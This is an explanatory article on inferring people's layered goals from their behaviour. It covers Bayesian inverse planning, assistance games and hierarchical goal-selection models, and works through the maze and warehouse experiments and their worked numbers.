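# Inferring hierarchical user goals: models of how people choose their goals in assistance and inverse planning

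## How a user's goal is inferred from behaviour

Goal inference is the task of working out what someone wants by watching what they do. Psychologists study how people infer each other's goals, and engineers build goal inference into robots and software assistants so that they can help without waiting for instructions. Most methods assume that the person's goal was drawn at random from a fixed list. Real goals are layered. For example, someone boils water to make tea, and makes tea because a guest has arrived.

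A helper who sees a person filling a kettle may not know whether the water is for tea or for poaching eggs. Fetching cups would be useful if the person is about to serve tea, but would only clutter the counter if they are poaching eggs. If the helper waits to find out, the person will probably have fetched the cups already. *MindZero* (2026) describes the same problem for assistants that must guess a goal while the person is still acting: a late guess leaves little to help with, and an early wrong guess makes the assistant work towards the wrong goal and then change course. The helper therefore needs to estimate early on how probable each goal is.

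### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the person stands, whether the kettle is full, where the cups are), a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward for each step. A planner looks for the actions that bring the most reward over time. One simple way to write a goal as a reward is to give a small negative reward for every step until the person reaches the goal, which makes the shortest plan the best one.

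People do not always take the best action, so the model has to leave room for slips. Write $Q_g(s,a)$ for the value of action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $g$, counting everything that follows. The standard *action model*, which gives the probability of each action under the current goal, is

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))}$$

Someone who acts this way is called *Boltzmann-rational*. They are more likely to choose better actions, and the constant $\beta$ sets how much more likely. Suppose one route to the tap takes three steps and another takes five, so their values are −3 and −5. With $\beta = 1$, the person chooses the short route with probability 0.88. This probability falls to 0.73 with $\beta = 0.5$ and rises to 0.98 with $\beta = 2$. With $\beta = 0$, the person chooses at random. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability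 of choosing a best action approaches 1, with ties split equally.

This formula treats all mistakes as random noise, so no value of $\beta$ can capture a predictable error, such as forgetting every morning that the milk has run out. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), a system that infers goals from descriptions in language, still uses the formula because it is common and can account for unsystematic mistakes.

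### Running a planner backwards

The action model goes from goals to actions. Bayes' rule turns it round:

$$P(g \mid a_{1:t}, s) \propto P(a_{1:t} \mid g, s)\; P(g \mid s)$$

The last term is the *goal prior*, the probability the observer gives each goal before seeing any action. The term before it comes from the action model. This method is called *inverse planning*, in which the observer asks which goal would have made a planner act as the person just did. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) set out the approach for simple animated figures, and *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) developed it into a general framework. The observer can also predict the next action by averaging the predictions under each goal, weighting each by how probable that goal now is.

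Some actions reveal little about a person's goal because they serve several goals equally well. Baker and colleagues give the example of a head chef who sends a cook for two raw eggs, which could be for a frittata or a soufflé. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) calculates how much a robot can learn from such an action when it and a person stack blocks into one of two shapes. Placing a block at the side is the only best move for shape A, while for shape B, placing a block on top is just as good. If the robot initially assigns probability $b$ to A and sees the side placement, its belief in A can rise to at most $2b/(1+b)$, however rational it assumes the person to be; a belief of 0.2, for example, can rise only to 0.33. If $b$ is below one third, the robot will still consider B more likely, so when the person wants A, it finishes the wrong shape whatever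 the person does.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a closely related approach that infers, from an agent's behaviour, the reward function the agent is pursuing. Russell (1998) first posed this problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins by characterising every reward function under which a given behaviour is optimal. There are usually many, and a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so the method needs a further rule or prior to choose among them.

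Inverse reinforcement learning and Bayesian inverse planning overlap heavily, and their mathematics is nearly the same when they use a prior over rewards and a Boltzmann action model. In practice, inverse reinforcement learning tends to fit the parameters of a reward function, whereas Bayesian inverse planning, according to *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), typically chooses from a finite set of goals or from simple symbolic ones. For example, an inverse planner observing someone with a kettle would start from a list of goals that includes "serve tea" and "cook breakfast". If the person is descaling the kettle and that goal isn't on the list, the planner can't infer it.

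### The assistance game

A robot can learn what a person wants and still not help them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two flaws in having a robot learn a person's reward and then pursue it as its own. One is that a robot that watches people drink coffee in the morning would learn to seek coffee for itself. On the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell says the robot should instead watch the morning routine once and, the next day, make the coffee while the person is washing.

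The other, more fundamental flaw is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching. People who know they have a helper will often act so as to be understood. For example, someone showing a helper how to make coffee may make it less efficiently than usual so that the steps are easier to follow.

Their remedy is a two-player game, which *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) treats as the base case of a wider class, the *assistance game*. Human and robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the human's goal. The opening state and $\theta$ are drawn together from a distribution $P_0$, and $\theta$ then stays fixed. Only the human sees $\theta$, but both players know $P_0$. As play goes on, the robot keeps a probability for each possible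 $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on those probabilities and the current state.

A toy example shows why a human would not always choose the items worth the most immediately. The human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$, with $\theta = 0.49$. Two staples are worth 1.02, while one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that expects the human to maximize immediate value sees two staples, infers a strong preference for them, and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human gives up 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 later.

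Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also varied how rational the robot expects the human to be, and the human lost least at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from it, while one that expects perfection can't tell apart the many goals that would have produced the same path, as in the stacked-blocks problem. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this problem by having the robot assume that the human chose the move in order to be understood.

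The assistance game describes what happens after $\theta$ is drawn, but its only account of where $\theta$ comes from is the distribution $P_0$. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which traces the idea to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and earlier "hidden-goal" decision processes, also draws the goal and initial state from a predefined distribution, which in its experiments is a dataset of houses. Its *human model*, the model of the user's behaviour used to train the assistant, depends only on the current state and the goal. Outside assistance games, *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) also combines a Boltzmann action model with an unconditional goal prior $P(g)$. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated game in which the hidden preference is indexed by round, which allows it to change between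 rounds but does not explain why it changes.

A fixed prior does little harm for a single isolated task, since $P_0$ can include whatever is known about what people tend to want in kitchens. It becomes a problem when one goal ends and the person takes up another.

### A model with three factors

A layered model adds a *top-level goal* $G$, the purpose for whose sake the person adopts the other goals in an episode. Below it, at each step $t$, the person has a current goal $g_t$, usually a *subgoal*, meaning a goal adopted as a step towards a higher one. With the states known, the probability of the whole episode is

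$$P(G, g_{1:T}, a_{1:T}) = P(G) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(g_t \mid G, g_{t-1}, s_t)\; P(a_t \mid s_t, g_t)$$

$P(G)$ is the prior over purposes. The middle factor is the *goal-selection model*, the probability that a person adopts a goal given the situation, the previous goal and the top-level goal. The last factor is the action model described earlier. Designers can learn each factor from data, write it by hand or leave it random, and the choice matters a good deal.

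*Random goal choice* is what remains when the middle factor depends on nothing, so that $P(g_t \mid G, g_{t-1}, s_t) = P(g_t)$. The top-level goal then drops out of the inference:

$$P(G \mid a_{1:T}) \propto P(G) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{g_t} P(g_t)\, P(a_t \mid s_t, g_t)$$

The product is the same for every $G$, so the observer's beliefs about purposes never change, however long it watches. A standard assistance game is the special case where the draw happens once, at the start, and the result stays fixed.

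A separate model of goal selection helps because people often choose a poor subgoal and then pursue it competently, like someone who walks briskly to the wrong cupboard. With a single planner and a single $\beta$, this can only be modelled as noisy walking. Adding a middle factor lets us model the bad choice separately from the good walking, but somebody has to supply another set of probabilities. The simpler model is enough when the person plans the whole task well. If $\theta$ is "serve tea", for example, a good planner will fill the kettle and then fetch the cups without a goal-selection model.

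*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* has a partial version. Its goal prior makes a goal more likely when the shortest plan to reach it has a lower cost, so the prior depends on the situation but not on any higher purpose. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the full product. It uses *hierarchical task networks*, which are written rules for splitting a task such as making soup into smaller tasks and finally into single actions. Its model also multiplies three probabilities: that the task splits in a certain way, that the resulting actions come in a certain order, and that the observer sees what it does. Splits with a lower cost are more likely, again by a Boltzmann formula. If cost is the number of subtasks, $\beta = 1$, and the only options are a split into two subtasks and a split into three, their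 probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27.

In Zhang and colleagues' model, the way a task splits does not depend on the starting state, and each action is drawn uniformly from those currently possible. Someone standing beside the onions is therefore no more likely to start with them, though they could be in a goal-selection model that conditions on $s_t$.

### The kettle, worked through

In this example, the helper initially considers "serve tea" and "cook breakfast" equally likely goals. The person's first subgoal is to fill the kettle with probability 0.8 if the goal is tea and 0.3 if it is breakfast. These invented numbers stand in for the goal-selection model. The example also assumes that the helper can see which subgoal the person is pursuing, so the action model isn't needed yet.

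The chance of seeing the kettle filled at all is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.55$. Of that, tea accounts for 0.4. So once the kettle is full,

$$P(\text{tea} \mid \text{kettle}) = \frac{0.4}{0.55} = 0.727$$

and breakfast has the other 0.273. Say that cups come next with probability 0.9 under tea and 0.2 under breakfast. The forecast is

$$P(\text{cups} \mid \text{kettle}) = 0.727 \times 0.9 + 0.273 \times 0.2 = 0.709$$

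A model that draws each goal afresh is back at even odds after the kettle and gives cups $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$. (That this equals the chance of seeing the kettle filled is a coincidence of the numbers.)

At this step, the layered model's better forecast (0.709 rather than 0.55) changes what the helper should do only if the harm from a wrong fetch is between about 1.2 and 2.4 times the benefit of a right one. If the harm and benefit are equal, the helper should go whenever cups are more likely than not, so it goes to the cupboard under both models. If the harm is twice the benefit, the probability of cups must exceed two thirds. The helper then still goes for cups under the layered model but waits under the model with fresh draws.

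A simpler model leaves out top-level goals and counts how often each subgoal follows each other subgoal. The resulting table would also give 0.709 for cups after the kettle, because the counts already average over tea and breakfast mornings. Including the top-level goal starts to improve the forecast one step later. Suppose the person does fetch cups. An observer who remembers both steps then gives tea a probability of $0.36/0.39 = 0.923$. The table uses only the latest subgoal, and cups alone would put tea at $0.45/0.55 = 0.818$, if cups are equally likely to come second whatever came first. If the teapot comes third with probability 0.8 under tea and 0.1 under breakfast, the observer's forecast for it is 0.746 and the table's is 0.673. This modest difference arises entirely because the observer's estimate of the goal retains the evidence from the kettle.

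Real observers rarely get such clear evidence. They might see a person walk towards the sink, which is about equally consistent with filling a kettle and rinsing a pan. They then have to use the action model again to spread probability over several subgoals before they can infer whether the goal is tea or breakfast.

### Three meanings of "hierarchy"

Researchers use the word "hierarchy" for at least three different arrangements, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

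In a hierarchy of ends and means, a person adopts the lower goal for the sake of the higher one. Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues (2020), in *Resource-rational models of human goal pursuit*, cite the psychologists Carver and Scheier, who place goals like "Make the world a better place" at the top and "Drink a sip of water" at the bottom. Prystawski and colleagues argue that people set small goals because nobody can plan a whole life at once, and it is much easier to deal with being thirsty and then decide what to do next. In the three-factor model, $G$ is the higher goal and $g_t$ is the lower one.

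A task's subtasks are its parts. *Everyday robotic action* (de Kleijn, Kachergis and Hommel, 2014) divides making tea into boiling water, putting a tea bag in the pot, pouring in the water and pouring out the tea. Hierarchical task networks record divisions like this one. *Hierarchies in Action and Motor Control* (Uithol, van Rooij and colleagues, 2012) argues that a hierarchy of parts cannot also be a hierarchy of causes. Nothing causes its own parts, so if getting milk simply consists of walking to the fridge, opening it and taking out the carton, then getting milk cannot cause the walk. A goal that causes behaviour must therefore exist separately from that behaviour.

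Uithol and colleagues also argue that causation alone cannot determine which level is highest, because influence in the motor system runs both up and down. They would rather order the levels by how long each lasts. Their account is of the brain, and an observer inferring someone's goals in a kitchen doesn't need as full an account. The three-factor model makes no claim about neurons. It already has a $G$ that outlasts each $g_t$, and it needs $G$ to shift the probabilities of the subgoals.

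Another kind of hierarchy uses skills as units. An *option* is a ready-made course of action, such as "go to the station", that a person or program chooses as a whole and that runs until it ends by itself. *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* explains that a controller that chooses only occasionally loses some precision but can plan much further ahead. "Fill the kettle" could be an option that includes reaching and turning taps. The option has no purpose of its own, and the same one can be used in making tea or breakfast.

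If the kettle is broken, someone who wants tea will probably boil water in a saucepan. An observer who models ends and means can expect this. A recogniser whose written recipe for tea mentions only a kettle cannot account for the saucepan unless its designer allowed for stray actions. An observer who has learned only a set of skills will recognise "fill the saucepan" when it happens, but will have no reason to connect it to tea.

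## The maze experiments: fixed goals, changing goals and subgoals

People often infer each other's goals, so one way to compare goal-selection models is to check whose inferences best match those of human observers. Baker and colleagues did this in 2009 with short animations of figures moving through mazes. Their opening example is a woman walking down a street who suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards the same goal she had from the start, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be rushing to her next goal.

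### Four ways to explain a detour

Baker and colleagues turned each explanation into a model. The models share one planner and differ only in their assumptions about goals. In the planner, the figure can move to any of the eight neighbouring squares or stand still. Each move carries a penalty equal to its length, standing still carries the same penalty as a straight step, and the penalties stop once the figure reaches the goal. The Boltzmann formula gives the probability of each move.

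In the fixed-goal model, M1, the figure has one goal for the whole path. A detour can then only be noise, which requires a low $\beta$.

In the changing-goal model, M2, the figure may change its goal after any move. Baker (2012), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, gives the exact rule:

$$P(g_t = i \mid g_{t-1} = j) = (1-\gamma)\,\delta_{ij} + \gamma\,\theta_i$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same goal and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_i$ is the probability of drawing goal $i$, usually the same for every goal. The figure keeps its goal with probability $1-\gamma$ and draws again with probability $\gamma$. The draw can return the same goal, so with $K$ equally likely goals, the goal changes with probability $\gamma(K-1)/K$.

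In the subgoal model, M3, the figure fixes its whole itinerary at the start. With probability $\kappa$ it adds a stop, chosen uniformly at random from all the squares of the maze, and after each stop it adds another with the same probability. It then chooses a final destination, also uniformly at random, and walks to each place in turn. In the experiments, Baker and colleagues allowed at most one stop. They call it a subgoal, but the term is slightly loose. The figure chooses the stop and the destination independently, so the stop is more like an errand, such as the letter the woman posts on her way somewhere else, than a step towards the destination.

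The last model, H, is a heuristic that uses only the figure's latest move and favours whatever goal that move approached. It is mathematically equivalent to M2 with $\gamma = 1$, where the figure picks a new goal at random before every move.

All four models use a hand-written planner and draw goals at random. The researchers fitted $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ to the participants' ratings.

### How changing goals make an observer forget

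If the figure draws new goals evenly, an observer who gives a goal probability $b$ should, before seeing the next move, revise it to

$$b' = (1-\gamma)\,b + \frac{\gamma}{K}$$

With three goals and $\gamma = 0.25$, a belief of 0.9 falls to $0.675 + 0.083 = 0.758$ in one step. If the next few moves favour no goal, the belief keeps falling towards one third and reaches 0.51 after four steps.

Forgetting lets the observer change their mind quickly. Suppose the observer gives goal A a probability of 0.9 and goals B and C 0.05 each. The figure then takes a step that is ten times as likely under goal B as under A or C. Under M1, B rises only to 0.34, and A is still the most likely goal at 0.62. Under M2 with $\gamma = 0.25$, B rises to 0.58 and becomes the most likely goal. Under H, B rises to 0.83, regardless of the figure's earlier steps.

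Published values of $\gamma$ are directly comparable only if they belong to the same formula. In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007), the conference forerunner of the 2009 paper, $\gamma$ is the probability of switching to a different goal, split equally among the other goals. Under that rule, the belief of 0.9 would fall to 0.69 at the same $\gamma$. The 2007 paper also swaps the labels, with M2 as the subgoal model and M3 as the changing-goal model.

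### Guessing the goal during the path

In the first experiment, 16 people from MIT's pool of volunteers watched 99 animations, which the researchers presented as videos of an intelligent alien species. Each maze was 17 squares wide and 9 high, with goals marked A, B and C and a wall rising from the bottom edge, and in some mazes the wall had a gap. Each animation paused partway along the path. The participants picked the most likely goal and then rated the other two relative to it on a nine-point scale.

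To avoid rewarding a model just for being flexible, Baker and colleagues fitted it to a random sample of the ratings and measured its correlation with the rest, 10,000 times over. The average correlations for all three experiments were:

| Model | Experiment 1: goal now | Experiment 2: goal earlier | Experiment 3: future path |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| M2, changing goal | **0.97** | **0.95** | 0.54 |
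| M3, subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | **0.96** |
| H, last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

M2 did best in the first experiment, with $\beta = 2.0$ and $\gamma = 0.25$. Its lead over H was statistically significant ($p = 0.032$) but tiny, because all four models made similar predictions for most of the animations.

The animations that distinguish the models are those where the wall has a gap and the figure has just got past it. Goal B was in the lower right corner, so a figure heading there should have gone through the gap. When the figure went around the wall instead and its latest move suited A and B equally well, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B. They were using the earlier part of the path, which H does not use. If the figure then stepped clearly towards B, they switched to B. M2 matched the participants in both cases, but after the step towards B, M1 still favoured A and M3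 shifted only weakly towards B.

The value 0.25 is a loose estimate, because values from 0.10 to 0.25 did about equally well. Every setting of M2 that Baker tested correlated above 0.9 with the ratings.

There is also no correct answer to when these figures changed their goals, because the researchers made each path by choosing a destination and a way past the wall. They scored each model on how closely it matched people's judgments. An assistant needs a model that infers the user's goals correctly, and that may not be the model that best matches people's judgments.

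### Guessing the goal afterwards

In the second experiment, a different group of 16 participants saw each path up to its last pause point. The researchers then marked an earlier point on the path and asked which goal the alien "had in mind" there. There were 95 of these questions. A model answers them by combining the moves before the marked point with the moves after it. If $\gamma$ is 0, the end of the path determines the goal for the whole path, and if $\gamma$ is 1, the model uses only the move at the marked point.

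M2 again did best, with H close behind, and the two models without goal changes, M1 and M3, did badly. M1 could not match the participants' varying answers because it has to give the same answer at every point on a path. M3's low score seems less fair. Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with M3's final destination, which also stays the same along the path, but a figure on its way to a stop could be said to have that stop as its goal. A subgoal model scored 0.78 in the 2007 version of the experiment, so M3's 0.58 is probably due partly to the details of the model.

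The best values for M2 were now $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.65$. Taken literally, this $\gamma$ means that the figure changes its goal on 43% of its moves, which seems implausibly often. Baker and colleagues suggest that the task may have raised $\gamma$, because participants asked about an earlier goal could infer that goals change. They had also told participants that scientists were unsure how the aliens decide where to go, which may explain the low $\beta$. Because the fitted $\gamma$ depends on how the researchers asked the question as well as on how the figure moved, a designer shouldn't copy it into an assistant.

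### When people infer a subgoal

In the third experiment, 23 people watched the same alien walk to the same goal up to four times, usually from different starting points. After each path, they saw two possible routes from a new starting point, one direct and one that bent through a particular square (a possible stop), and rated which the alien was more likely to take. The researchers varied whether the example paths were direct, whether there was a wall, and how far that square was from the goal.

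Here M3 fitted best, with $\beta = 5$ and $\kappa = 0.6$. M1 always predicted the direct route, so its predictions had no relation to the ratings. M2 had to be extended before it could predict new paths. Even then, it could learn that the alien heads for the stop half the time and for the goal half the time, but not that the stop comes first.

This task favoured subgoals because the evidence for a stop could build up over several paths. One bent path is weak evidence for a stop, since a stop in the right square can explain almost any bend. M3's prior accounts for this because it is spread over every square. The maze had 136 squares, so if $\kappa = 0.6$ is the chance of a single stop, a stop at one particular square is initially about 90 times less probable than no stop. Suppose, as an invented example, that each bent path is five times as likely with that stop as without it. The odds are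 then 18 to 1 against the stop after one path, but slightly in its favour after three, because $5^3 = 125$ is more than 90.

The participants' ratings followed this pattern. They became surer of a stop as they saw more paths bend through the same square, and large detours persuaded them more than small ones. When the bend was just the shortest way around a wall, they did not infer a stop. The exact value of $\kappa$ made almost no difference. With $\beta$ above 1.5, any value from 0.05 to 0.95 did well. A later warehouse experiment also uses many paths to infer subgoals, to help the worker.

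### Choosing between the models

The best model of human goal inference depended on the task. Baker and colleagues suspect that people use the behaviour they see to decide what *kind* of goal to look for. To check whether this would be reasonable, they calculated the probability each model assigns to all the paths in an experiment taken together. This probability was highest for M2 in the first two experiments and for M3 in the third, and these were also the models that best matched people's inferences. The log-likelihoods were −641.9 for M2 and −651.6 for M3 in the first experiment, and −294.3 for M2 and −236.5 for M3 in the third.

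This makes the idea plausible but doesn't test it directly. A direct test would be to show the same people both sorts of path and see whether they switch. The calculation also shows that a model can match people's ratings well while explaining the paths poorly. H was the worst explanation of the paths in the first experiment (−778.5), but it still correlated at 0.96 with the ratings. An assistant could keep both M2 and M3 and adjust how much it trusts each as the evidence comes in, rather than choosing between them in advance.

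### A constant rate of change in a robot arm

Jain and Argall (2019), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, applied goal change at a constant rate to a robot arm that helps a person steer it with a joystick. They used the 2007 form of the rule, set the chance of a change by hand at 0.1 per update, and fitted $\beta$ to data from a pilot experiment. They compared this method with an "amnesic" one that uses only the arm's current distance to each object, much like H, and a "memory-based" one that uses the whole path towards a single goal, like M1. In studies with 12 people who had never used such an arm, their method did better than the existing ones.

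The arm's confidence is the difference in probability between the two most probable goals. The arm gives no help when this gap is 0.30 or less, and the most help when it is above 0.90. Suppose three goals have probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, a gap of 0.85. If the next readings give no evidence for any goal over the others, the gap shrinks by 15% with each update, and the arm stops helping after seven updates. This is sensible when a user hesitates, but the rate is set per update, not per second. The help would end in under a second at ten updates a second, but after about seven seconds at one update a second, so a designer who changes the speed of the loop also has to change the rate.

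### No reason for the next goal

Neither M2 nor M3 explains why anyone takes up a new goal. In M2, $\gamma$ is the same everywhere, so a figure that has just reached A is no more likely to choose a new goal than one halfway there. In M3, the figure does move on when it reaches its stop, but the stop is a randomly chosen square. In the kitchen example, under M2, someone who has just filled the kettle would go on filling it with probability $1-\gamma$ plus the probability of redrawing the same goal. Fetching cups and fetching a frying pan would be equally likely alternatives, because M2 doesn't take into account whether the person is making tea.

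The maze experiments could hardly have exposed the weakness of treating every possible next goal as equally likely. Their goals A, B and C are letters on a grid with no purpose connecting them, so no observer had reason to expect C to follow A. In a kitchen, where a purpose does connect the goals, the same assumption leaves out most of what a helper would want to know. Later work on mice and economic games replaces the single constant $\gamma$ with switching rules learned from data.

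Adding a purpose need not make the inference too slow. Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues prove in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* that computers can find the most probable goals efficiently in M1, M2 and M3, provided each variable has a limited number of possible values. In their version of M3, unlike in Baker's, each subgoal depends on both the previous subgoal and a top-level goal, as in the three-factor model with the situation left out.

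Inferring goals becomes difficult when a person may pursue many at once. If each of 20 goals may be active or not, there are about a million combinations. Blokpoel and colleagues prove that this version of the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. It stays manageable if the person pursues only a few goals at once, as when someone makes tea while boiling eggs.

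## The warehouse experiment: learning a worker's subgoals in order to help

Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2016), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, built a model that learns which stops belong to a job from a handful of a worker's paths. They compared the model with people's judgments and then used it to run a simulated helper. The stops are items that the job requires, rather than any square, as in model M3 of the maze experiments. The same job can require different items on different deliveries.

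### The job

The warehouse has three destinations, A, B and C, and nine items in three rows of three. Each job has one destination and one or more item lists. A list names one to three items, at most one from each row, so there are 63 possible lists. For each delivery, a scheduler picks one of the job's lists, and the worker collects those items and takes them to the destination. The observer sees only the worker's path.

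The rules also encourage workers to pick up "add-on" items, but only when this adds no steps. If the list is [2, 8] and item 5 lies on a shortest route, the worker can take 5 as well. An observer who sees the worker pass items 2, 5 and 8 can't tell from that path alone whether 5 was on the list.

### Detours as evidence

To calculate how probable a path is under a given list, the model cuts the path into legs. In leg $m$ the worker heads for subgoal $g_m$, choosing each move by the Boltzmann rule, and on arrival starts the next leg. The probability of the path $s$ under the ordered list $g$ is the product over all the moves:

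$$P(s \mid g) = \prod_{m} \; \prod_{t \,\in\, \text{leg } m} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, g_m)$$

If the path misses an item on the list, its probability under that list is zero.

The worker loses 2 points for each move and earns 100 for completing the delivery. Nakahashi and colleagues set $\beta$ to 6, so the modeled worker rarely makes mistakes. If the destination is straight ahead and the worker steps left, the sidestep wastes two moves, one out and one back, and is worth 4 points less than a step ahead. For a worker who only wanted to reach the destination, the sidestep would be $e^{6 \times 4}$, or about 26 billion, times less likely than the step ahead. But the sidestep is likely under the model if a listed item lies to the left. A single detour is therefore near-conclusive evidence that an item on that side is on the list.

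Without detours, the evidence builds up slowly. If half of the shortest routes pass item 5, a worker who needs it is twice as likely to pass it as one who doesn't, so each path through item 5 doubles the odds that it is on the list. Eight such paths multiply the odds by 256. The add-on rule weakens this argument somewhat, because the model treats equally short routes as equally likely, but a worker who is keen on add-ons would favour routes with more items and so pass item 5 more than half the time, even without needing it.

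### Inferring how many lists there are

If a job had only one list, the observer could multiply the probabilities of all its paths under each possible list and see which list explains them best. When there may be several lists, the observer must also group the paths by list, without knowing how many groups there are. Nakahashi and colleagues therefore use a *Dirichlet process*, a prior that allows any number of groups.

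Statisticians often describe it as a Chinese restaurant with endless tables. The customers are paths, and all the paths at one table share one item list. If $n_k$ paths already sit at table $k$ when path $i$ arrives, then

$$P(\text{join table } k) = \frac{n_k}{i-1+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{new table}) = \frac{\alpha}{i-1+\alpha}$$

Each new table gets a list drawn uniformly at random. The constant $\alpha$ controls how likely a path is to open a new table. Nakahashi and colleagues set it to 0.015, so the second path joins the first with probability $1/(1+\alpha) = 0.985$, and all eight paths of a job share a table with probability 0.96. The prior probability that the job has a single list is therefore high.

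Suppose seven paths share a table and the eighth fits their list badly. The prior favours joining them over starting a new table by 7 to 0.015, or about 467 to 1, and a new table would also have to draw the right list out of 63. If only one other list fits the eighth path, it must therefore explain that path about 29,400 times better than the shared list does. A single sidestep, at 26 billion to one, is easily enough, but passing an item that lies on half of the shortest routes counts for only a factor of two. If the eighth path misses an item on the shared list, either the path must leave the table or the table's list must change.

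### Computing the answer

There are 4,140 ways to group eight paths, which a computer could still go through one by one, but there are about 52 trillion ways to group twenty. Neal (2000), in *Markov Chain Sampling Methods for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models*, reviews methods that sample likely groupings instead. Nakahashi and colleagues use one of these, *Gibbs sampling*, which redraws one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed:

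1. Seat every path at its own table, and draw a list for it in proportion to how well each list explains that path.
2. Take one path away from its table. Weight each occupied table by the number of other paths there, times the probability of this path under the table's list. Weight a new table by $\alpha$ times the path's average probability over all the lists. Draw a table in proportion to these weights, and draw a list for it if it is new. Repeat for every path.
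3. Redraw each table's list in proportion to how well each list explains all the paths now sitting there.
4. Record which lists are in use and return to step 2.

They ran this for 5,000 rounds, with a burn-in of 1,000 so that the starting arrangement wouldn't affect the results. They estimated the probability that the job has a given list by the share of rounds that used that list.

Step 2 would be the hard part in a larger warehouse. A computer can average over all 63 lists, but with millions it would have to try a few at random, and Neal warns that perhaps none of those would fit the path. The sampler would then open new tables too rarely and settle on the wrong answer.

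An earlier method, *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a prior of this kind to divide demonstrations into parts with simple rewards. It groups single moves and ignores their order in time, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) explains. Nakahashi and colleagues group whole paths instead, so they can learn ordered lists of subgoals, including several lists for the same job.

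### Comparison with people

In Experiment 1, 29 adults in the United States learned the rules on a practice job and then judged 22 others. For each job, they saw eight paths and said how many item lists there were and which items were on each. Each job had one or two lists. In some jobs, the worker could collect everything without leaving a shortest route, so participants had no detours to use as evidence.

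The researchers compared the share of participants who named each list with the probability that each model gave it:

| Model | How it finds the lists | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant process | Groups the paths and infers a list for each group | **0.973** |
| Independent | Infers a list for each path separately | 0.644 |
| Copy | Takes the longest list each path could have served | 0.495 |
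| Logical possibility | Scores a list by the share of paths that pass all its items | 0.267 |

The independent model is the most informative comparison because it has the same planner and the same prior over lists, and lacks only the assumption that paths tend to share a list. That assumption therefore accounts for the gap between 0.644 and 0.973.

One job had only the list [5]. Every path passed item 5, usually after a detour, but also passed at least one other item, so the copy model could never propose [5] on its own. The participants and the restaurant model both favoured it. Another job had the lists [1] and [3], and none of its paths included a detour. The participants and the restaurant model still found both lists, because workers passed those items too regularly for it to be chance.

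The correlation of 0.973 probably overstates the model's accuracy a little, because it covers every possible list for every job, and most lists must have been easy for both people and the model to rule out. The competing models had the same advantage, though, so the ranking of the models still holds. Nakahashi and colleagues also report only one value of $\alpha$, without the held-out test that Baker and colleagues used in the mazes.

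Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, later used the same prior to sort paths by the reward function behind them. With two kinds of simulated expert, their sampler sorted all 20 paths correctly. With three kinds, it scored only 0.48 to 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing $\alpha$ didn't help, because two of the three kinds often walked through the same places. This suggests that in the warehouse, two lists that lead workers along the same routes would be just as hard to separate.

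People may also stop reasoning like the model when there are many ways to reach a goal. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2018) showed 47 people part of an agent's path as it gathered parts for a product, with several copies of each part to choose from. Full inverse planning, which considers every plan, correlated at 0.765 with people's guesses about the product, while a model biased towards easily predicted plans reached 0.916. The study used tasks designed to make the two models disagree, so the gap is larger than it would be in a typical task. Still, full inverse planning matched people's guesses less well when the agent had more kinds of part left to collect, which suggests that people consider only a few plans. The warehouse participants had an easier problem because they saw whole paths and had 63 lists to consider.

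### The Worker and the Helper

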